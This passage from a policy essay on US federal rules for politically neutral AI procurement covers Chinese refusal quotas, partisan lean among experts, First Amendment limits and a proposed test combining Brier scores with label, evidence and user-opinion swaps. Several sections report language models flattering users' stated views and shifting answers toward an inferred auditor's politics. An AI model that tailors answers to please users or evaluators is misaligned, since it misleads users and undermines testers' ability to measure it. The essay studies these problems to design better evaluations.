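2. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.
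3. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, including questions about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them.

A Chinese developer therefore knows the pass marks in advance, whereas GSA's drafts did not give American vendors that information. The limit on refusals also stops a model from avoiding every sensitive subject. Clear criteria like these help a developer comply, but they don't make the model's answers true. An accurate answer about Tiananmen would break the political rule, so the developer has to make the model refuse or give an approved account. The truth of the answers depends on whether the people who set the criteria will accept findings they dislike.

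The American rules are much narrower. They apply to what the government buys, and they don't name an official ideology that models must uphold. Users who distrust a federal chatbot can choose another, and American vendors can sue.

### Experts and developers who lean one way

Supporters of the federal rules worry instead about experts and developers deciding what the evidence shows. If most of them share one party's politics, they may mistake their own views for the evidence, and a model that learned from them would reproduce their errors.

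Professors, scientists and technology workers in the United States lean Democratic. Mitchell Langbert looked up the voter registration of 8,688 professors at 51 leading liberal arts colleges and reported in 2018 that Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 10.4 to 1. The ratio was 1.6 to 1 in engineering, 5.5 to 1 in economics, 16.8 to 1 in psychology and 43.8 to 1 in sociology. Small colleges may not represent universities in general, but the Pew Research Center found a similar imbalance in 2009 among members of the country's largest general scientific society, of whom 55% were Democrats and 6% Republicans. Employees of the large technology companies have also given most of their political donations to Democrats in recent elections.

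There is good evidence that researchers' views can affect their results, although a lean in party registration doesn't prove a bias in research. George Borjas and Nate Breznau analysed an experiment in which 71 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The organisers had asked the researchers beforehand for their views on immigration. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support for the programmes, and teams that opposed it tended to find that it reduced support. They reached these results through their choices of statistical method. Other participants, who didn't know whose methods they were judging, rated the methods of the more ideological teams lower.

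Experts can also present a value judgment as a finding. In June 2020, more than 1,200 American health professionals and their supporters signed an open letter that opposed protests against lockdowns but declined to condemn protests against racism as a risk for spreading COVID-19. They argued that racism was itself a danger to public health. That danger may justify accepting more risk for one protest than for another, but the virus spreads the same way at both. A few months earlier, 27 scientists had condemned "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin in a letter in *The Lancet*, before anyone had the evidence to rule out a laboratory accident. A model trained to defer to such statements would have been overconfident.

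Defenders of expert judgment also have some evidence. Diego Reinero and colleagues examined 194 psychology findings that other researchers had tried to replicate, and reported in 2020 that findings with a liberal slant held up about as often as conservative ones. This eases concern about fabricated or careless results, though a biased question can produce the same biased answer every time. Economists also reach conclusions that most of their own party dislikes. When the University of Chicago asked a panel of leading economists in 2012 whether rent control had made housing in cities such as New York more affordable and better, 2% agreed and 81% disagreed.

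The calculation for the CDC's change of position also applies to agreement among experts. Their agreement is strong evidence if they would have reached a different conclusion had the facts been different, but not if their politics would have led them to the same one regardless. Economists are mostly Democrats and had no political reason to reject rent control, so their conclusion deserves nearly full weight. A consensus among sociologists on a claim that favors the left deserves more scrutiny, particularly if the data can be analyzed in many ways. American party politics is very unlikely to have influenced the Danish vaccine studies.

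The worry about experts is a good reason to check their work and to include dissenters when a developer hires raters or a tester writes an answer key. But presidents choose political appointees partly for their views, so the same worry is a poor reason to let appointees decide what the evidence shows.

### The First Amendment

The First Amendment prevents the government from controlling private speech, but it has much more freedom when it spends its own money. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a law that told officials to consider decency when awarding arts grants. The Court reasoned that when the government acts as a patron, "the consequences of imprecision are not constitutionally severe". This makes it harder for a vendor to argue that "ideological" is unconstitutionally vague, even though a vagueness challenge to the tax exemption test succeeded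 in *Big Mama Rag*.

The government can attach only some conditions to its funding. In a 2013 case brought by the Alliance for Open Society International, the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal funds to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its own programme paid for, but this condition also affected the groups' speech outside the programme. An agency that asks for a special system prompt is specifying the product it wants. If it insists on changes to model weights that the developer also uses to serve the public, the condition starts to resemble the one in the 2013 case.

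The government also generally may not cancel a contract to punish a contractor's speech, as the Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). A 2026 dispute tested this limit. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to lift its restrictions on some military uses of its models. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation, finding that it was probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. ACT cited the dispute, which was not about neutrality, as a sign that arbitrary decisions about AI contracts are "not just theoretical".

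It is less clear whether a chatbot's answers count as anybody's speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as protected expression, and held that a state can't override such choices to achieve a better balance of views. Training a model to answer in a certain way resembles those choices, but the developer doesn't pick the individual answers. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not yet prepared to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbot was speech.

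A vendor might have a simpler, procedural argument. Baker Botts notes that a procurement policy with significant effects outside the agency normally can't take effect until 60 days after publication for comment, and GSA at first allowed only 14 days for comments on the March draft. This argument is weaker against the October clause, which took effect four months after GSA published the June draft, although the wording had changed in between. No court seems to have ruled on the neutrality requirement itself.

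## A test that scores accuracy and even treatment together

Federal officials have wide freedom to decide how they test a model, so it matters whether a test exists that would reward honest answers and still catch partisan ones. The most promising design separates the factual parts of a question from the parts about values. A model passes if it meets three conditions:

- On empirical claims, it gives accurate and informative probabilities, as measured by the Brier score (lower is better).
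- Its errors are equally frequent and equally large on both sides' claims (equal accuracy).
- On questions of value, it treats both sides equally well.

Nobody seems to have run such a test in full, but researchers have tried several of its parts.

### Three models on one list

Suppose sides A and B each have ten claims on the list, and eight of A's and five of B's are true. Model 1 assigns a 90% probability to every true claim and 10% to every false one. Model 2 assigns 50% to every claim. Model 3 is biased toward A and assigns 90% to all of A's claims and 10% to all of B's.

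| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, A's claims | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Brier score, B's claims | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Brier score, all claims | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Gap in Brier score between sides | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Average probability, A's claims | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Average probability, B's claims | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Gap in average endorsement | 0.24 | 0 | 0.80 |

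A tester who required equal endorsement would choose Model 2, which gives users no information. Under the joint test she would choose Model 1, which endorses A's claims more often only because more of them are true. She needs to require both equal accuracy on the two sides' claims and good overall accuracy. Equal accuracy alone can't distinguish the models, because both have a Brier score gap of zero, and a model with a good overall score could still be excellent on one side's claims and mediocre on the other's.

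Equal accuracy still doesn't show which side a model's errors help, so the tester should also report a signed error for each side:

$$\text{signed error} = \text{average probability given} - \text{share of claims that are true}$$

Suppose Model 4 answers like Model 1, except that it gives 10% to two of A's true claims and 90% to two of B's false ones. Its Brier score is 0.17 on both sides, but its signed error is 0.58 − 0.80 = −0.22 on A's claims and 0.66 − 0.50 = +0.16 on B's, so it underrates A and overrates B. Model 2 gets −0.30 and 0, so hedging on everything favours the side with fewer true claims. The tester has to allow a small margin, because even Model 1 gets −0.06 and 0. It is slightly underconfident, and A has more true claims than B.

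She should also avoid penalizing models for a gap between their scores on the two sides' claims. If a model scored 0.05 on A's claims and 0.10 on B's, its developer could close the gap by making it less accurate on A's. Ranking models by the worse of their two Brier scores removes this incentive. A model still does best by reporting its real probabilities, since they give it the lowest expected score on each side.

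### Choosing and settling the claims

The results depend heavily on which claims are tested, so neither side should choose them alone. Under two-sided nomination, a panel from each side submits equal numbers of claims made by its own side and by the other. A's panel will presumably pick A's strongest claims and B's weakest, and B's panel will do the reverse, so each side's list should contain both true and false claims.

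A panel could still nominate obscure claims from its own side that the model is likely to get wrong, then complain of bias. The rules can limit this by accepting only claims from speeches, advertisements or widely shared posts. People from both parties could also research each claim for a fixed time to gauge its difficulty, so that the tester can compare claims that are similarly hard.

Rival parties have cooperated on something similar. The election test *Polistemics* takes its statements from the *Wahl-O-Mat* in Germany and the *StemWijzer* in the Netherlands, online tools that compare voters' views with party positions. Citizens, parties and researchers curate the material together. But a party has authority over its own position, not over facts about vaccines or wages.

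Both sides should therefore agree how to settle the claims before anyone sees the model's answers, and preferably before they know which claims the tester will draw. For a claim about unemployment, they might name the statistical series that will settle it. Other claims could go to three referees who publish their reasons, one from each side and a third chosen by those two. Claims about figures that nobody has published yet are especially useful, because the model can't have memorised the answer and neither side can adapt the procedure to suit it.

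A real test needs far more than ten claims a side. Take a calibrated model that gives every claim either 90% or 10%. Its penalty is 0.01 nine times in ten and 0.81 otherwise, which gives a standard deviation of 0.24. With *n* unrelated claims on each side, the 95% margin of error on the gap in Brier score is about

$$1.96 \times 0.24 \times \sqrt{2/n}$$

This is 0.21 with ten claims per side, 0.07 with 100 and 0.03 with 500. A perfectly fair model could easily show a gap of 0.1 in a test as small as the example.

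### Swapping the label

Brier scores measure how accurate a model's answers were, but not whether party names influenced them. In a label swap, the tester keeps the claim and evidence the same but changes the party of the person making the claim. The model's answer should stay the same. For example, the tester could invent a drug trial and attribute the claim that the drug works to a Republican senator in one version and a Democratic senator in another.

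People often fail such tests. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment in which Democrats and Republicans agreed more with uncontroversial sayings when they thought a politician from their own party had said them.

Language models can also fail to treat parties evenly. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on real motions, first with no party named and then with each party in that parliament named in turn, 15 of them in the Dutch case. It scored each motion +1 if naming the party changed a no to a yes, −1 for the reverse and 0 for no change, and used these scores to build an Entity Bias Index. Party names affected the models' votes in all three sets of motions. A tester who uses a measure like this should also report how many answers changed, because ten changes in each direction would average to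 zero.

The version with no name is a baseline that shows whether a model favours one party or penalises the other. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) sets out such a design for Spain, in which a model plays invented voters who judge the same posts with no author and with each of three party leaders as the author. The analysis includes a pairing of voter and post only if all four judgments are available, so a difference between leaders can't come from the posts or the voters.

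Both of those studies concern political opinions. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) gave seven commercial models 800 PolitiFact claims whose truth was known, and varied only the poster's job, such as line cook or accountant. None of the models doubted the lower-status posters more. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly more lenient towards them, by 0.62 points on a 100-point scale. Party names could still have an effect, as they did in earlier work that AlDahoul and Zaki cite.

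A label can also be legitimate evidence. All seven models were more doubtful of a poster who had two earlier posts rated false, which is reasonable. If a party's politicians had a poor record on some subject, a model with little other evidence might reasonably trust them less. The tester should therefore supply enough evidence to make the speaker's record nearly irrelevant, or ask the model to judge only the evidence. She also has to avoid claims whose meaning depends on the speaker, such as "my party cut the deficit". AlDahoul and Zaki varied posters' party only on politically neutral claims, to separate the party's effect from the claim's.

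The reason a model's rating changed may remain unclear. A 2025 experiment found that four AI systems agreed less with policy statements attributed to "a person from China", and the researchers called this anti-Chinese bias. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* argues that the researchers' clearest examples point to a narrower explanation, and that a changed rating doesn't show how the model interpreted the label. The model's written reasoning can suggest an explanation, but it may not describe the process that produced the rating.

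### Swapping the evidence

A model that always answers 50% passes every label swap but fails the evidence swap. In the evidence swap, the tester keeps the party's name, substitutes evidence that points the other way, and checks whether the answer changes.

*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) reports one such swap. The researchers had models predict votes on 47 proposals, then replaced the debate speeches with generated ones that took the opposite side. Llama3-70B, playing individual members, had voted in favour too often. With the reversed speeches it leaned slightly against, and the members it played from the political extremes changed their votes most often. Two Qwen models did not change their votes at all, an insensitivity that a label swap alone would not reveal.

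*Polistemics* uses both swaps, replacing party names with labels such as "Party A" and, separately, replacing a party's stated position with that of its most distant opponent. The three models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, handled the substituted positions almost as well as the real ones, staying within one percentage point of a 97% baseline. Hiding the party names had mostly small effects.

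That good result also shows a weakness in evidence swaps. The models got credit for faithfully reporting substituted documents that were wrong about the real parties. On a factual question, the same behaviour would be credulous. A model trained on the large Danish vaccine studies should hardly change its answer when the tester shows it the retracted study of 12 children. If it assigns a probability of 0.1% to the claim of a link with autism, and the retracted study is twice as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false, the probability should rise only to 0.2%. Referees should therefore agree beforehand how far each piece of evidence ought to move the answer, or the tester should use invented cases about which the model has no prior information.

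The user's opinion needs a swap of its own, because a model that agrees with everybody can seem even-handed. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, added a user's view to questions that have no objectively right answer and measured how much it mattered:

$$S = \log_{10}\frac{\Pr(\text{model picks an answer} \mid \text{user favours it})}{\Pr(\text{model picks an answer} \mid \text{user opposes it})}$$

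A score of 0 means that the user's view had no effect, and 1 means that the model was ten times as likely to pick an answer when the user favoured it as when the user opposed it. The formula adds a millionth to both probabilities to avoid dividing by zero. Most scores for the six models were positive, and scores rose as users sounded more certain. Mistral Large 3 reached 5.97 in one condition, which implies that it picked the answer about 93% of the time when the user favoured it and never when the user opposed it.

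Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped some and made others worse. Worked examples that led the model to consider the opposite opinion before answering helped much more, cutting Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02 with the most certain users. Bhalla and Gligorić report that the models still responded to genuine evidence. But Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to contradict confident users, and the examples made it do so more. The joint test should present each factual claim three times, from a user who believes it, one who doubts it and one with no stated view, and the Brier score should be about the same for all three.

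### Treating values evenly

The question "Should schools require the measles vaccine?" has a factual part and an evaluative part. The accuracy score covers only the factual part, whether the vaccine causes autism. The evaluative part is how to weigh parents' freedom against the safety of other children. The tester checks that part for even treatment by asking the AI for the best case for the requirement and the best case against it.

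The existing paired-prompt tests can do this if the tester gives the grader model the settled facts. The grader can then ignore differences that come from the facts and compare the rest, such as effort, tone and fairness to opponents. An essay against the requirement could argue strongly from parental freedom without claiming that the vaccine causes autism, and should not lose marks for leaving that claim out. The tester needs to score slant as well as helpfulness because, as Phan and colleagues point out, a model can score well on helpfulness by adopting whatever view the prompt suggests.

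Readers' approval, which Stray and colleagues measured, is also suitable here, because accuracy is scored separately.

Testers need to check grader models against texts of known slant. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three graders, chosen to span the political range of the models tested, scored three texts on a scale where positive means left. The left-leaning text averaged 50.1, the right-leaning text −62.3 and the balanced text 15.5. A developer who trained a model to score zero with these graders might push it to the right of the balanced text. But there was only one balanced text, and it may have leaned left. Testers should use many texts that people from both parties agree are balanced.

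### Claims nobody can settle

The referees will fail to settle some claims, such as whether a moderate minimum wage reduces employment. If the tester drops all of these from the test, she can't penalise a model for being too sure about open questions, a fault models seem to have. In *Polistemics*, average scores fell from 97% with clear evidence to 80% when two passages contradicted each other. On the German questions, GPT and Qwen often adopted the position in the first passage.

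She can keep claims that have no settled answer and ask the referees for a range of reasonable probabilities. If they agree on 30% to 70%, an answer of 95% loses marks whichever side it favours. This score measures agreement with the referees rather than with the facts, so she should report it separately from the Brier score. Label swaps work on these claims as well as on any others.

Referees could also refuse to settle a claim because the answer would embarrass their side. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to every claim B makes, and B's referee blocks all five of B's false claims. The model's Brier score on B's claims improves from 0.41 to 0.01, and its bias disappears from the results. Blocking wouldn't help an accurate model or make it fail, but it could let a bad one pass. Letting the third referee break ties and publishing the blocked claims with each referee's reasons would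 both help.

### Selective emphasis in long answers

A model could give accurate probabilities when a tester asks for numbers and still mislead users in ordinary conversation by reporting only the facts that help one side. Suppose there is a 90% probability that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing, and a 90% probability that it helps current tenants stay in their homes. Opponents stress the first effect and supporters stress the second. The model would mislead a user who asked about the policy if it discussed only the first.

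The tester can measure the omission by asking readers for their own probabilities after they read the answer. Suppose they give the opponents' claim 85% and the supporters' claim 50%, because they learned nothing about the latter. Their expected Brier score is then worse than it would be after an ideal answer, by (0.90 − 0.85)² = 0.0025 on the opponents' claim and (0.90 − 0.50)² = 0.16 on the supporters'. The answer served one side far better, though every sentence in it may have been true. The same method can detect a model that states 99% when asked for a number but writes "experts disagree" when asked in words.

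Readers bring their own politics, so the tester should recruit them from both sides and compare them with similar people who saw no answer. To help her choose which claims to ask about, a panel from each side can again list the facts it thinks a fair answer must convey. An answer can't include everything, so she should require the panels to keep their lists short.

Tone is harder to score. *Polistemics* found that models softened the parties' language, most of all for the right-wing AfD, and that hiding party names reduced the softening most for the AfD. A label swap on long answers can therefore reveal unequal treatment that short answers would miss. But the graders disagreed more about softened language than about other signs of partiality, so a tester should give it less weight.

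### Gaming the test

Developers will train for any test that affects sales. Phan and colleagues used a small training set to put Qwen3-14B at the top of their rankings, so a vendor could score highly on even treatment with little training data and without any gain in accuracy. The training also made the model value the lives of people from different groups more equally, so the improvement wasn't just memorisation.

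Keeping the questions secret and the rules public prevents the simplest cheating. The tester can publish a digital fingerprint of the question file in advance, so anyone can later confirm that she didn't change the questions after seeing the answers. After each round she can release the used questions and write new ones.

Models may also adapt their answers to whoever seems to be testing them. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that a hint of a conservative questioner moved all six models' answers right by 0.060 to 0.092 on the researchers' scale, while a liberal hint moved them left by only 0.003 to 0.017. The models that leaned furthest left without a hint also moved most. One explanation is that models answer as if a liberal were asking unless something suggests otherwise, so part of the lean that political tests measure may be sycophancy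 toward the tester. The joint test should therefore use questions in the style of ordinary users and vary the apparent politics of the person asking.

### What it would cost

Running the models costs little compared with the rest of the test. With 500 claims from each side, three labels (none, A and B), three kinds of user and two sets of evidence, the tester needs 18,000 short answers from each model. AlDahoul and Zaki sent 36,000 requests to each of seven commercial models, so a university laboratory can run a test of this size.

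Human referees cost more. Three of them spending two hours on each of 1,000 claims would need 6,000 hours, or $450,000 at an assumed $75 an hour. Measuring what readers learn from long answers would add to that cost. Stray and colleagues collected 208,152 evaluations to cover only 20 issues. A single agency is unlikely to pay for this each time it buys a chatbot, but it can use one set of claims to test every vendor in a purchasing round. A smaller test would be cheaper but could detect only large gaps between the parties. With 100 claims a side, a difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

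### Whether the federal rules allow it

Memorandum M-26-04 allows the joint test but doesn't require it. Agencies may ask vendors for bias test results and accuracy scores, and could ask for both on the same claims. They may also use what vendors disclose to compare bids, if the solicitation includes relevant criteria, so a good score could help a vendor win a contract. The memorandum doesn't govern work on government-wide tests, so a central office is free to build one.

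GSA's October clause goes further, because the government can run "automated assessments" itself, as Will reports. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that these tests can run on the system as the contractor has configured it for federal users, and that the contractor must make its best efforts to provide the tools. That would stop a vendor from submitting a specially prepared model. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, as *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains, so a vendor couldn't use its own terms to forbid the testing. A program can run the Brier scores and the swaps once people have settled the claims, so both fit the word "automated." A panel of human readers fits less well, though agencies can presumably show people the answers they have paid for.

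Timing could be a problem. Zava reports that before replacing a model, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to the new model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days if it is a major version and 15 if it is a minor one. Nobody could nominate and settle 1,000 claims in 15 days, so the tester would need to have a stock of unused claims ready.

The same wording would also let an official test whether models endorse each side equally and suspend Model 1 for agreeing with A too often. An agency could prevent that by defining bias in the contract as unequal accuracy on factual claims and unequal treatment on questions of value.
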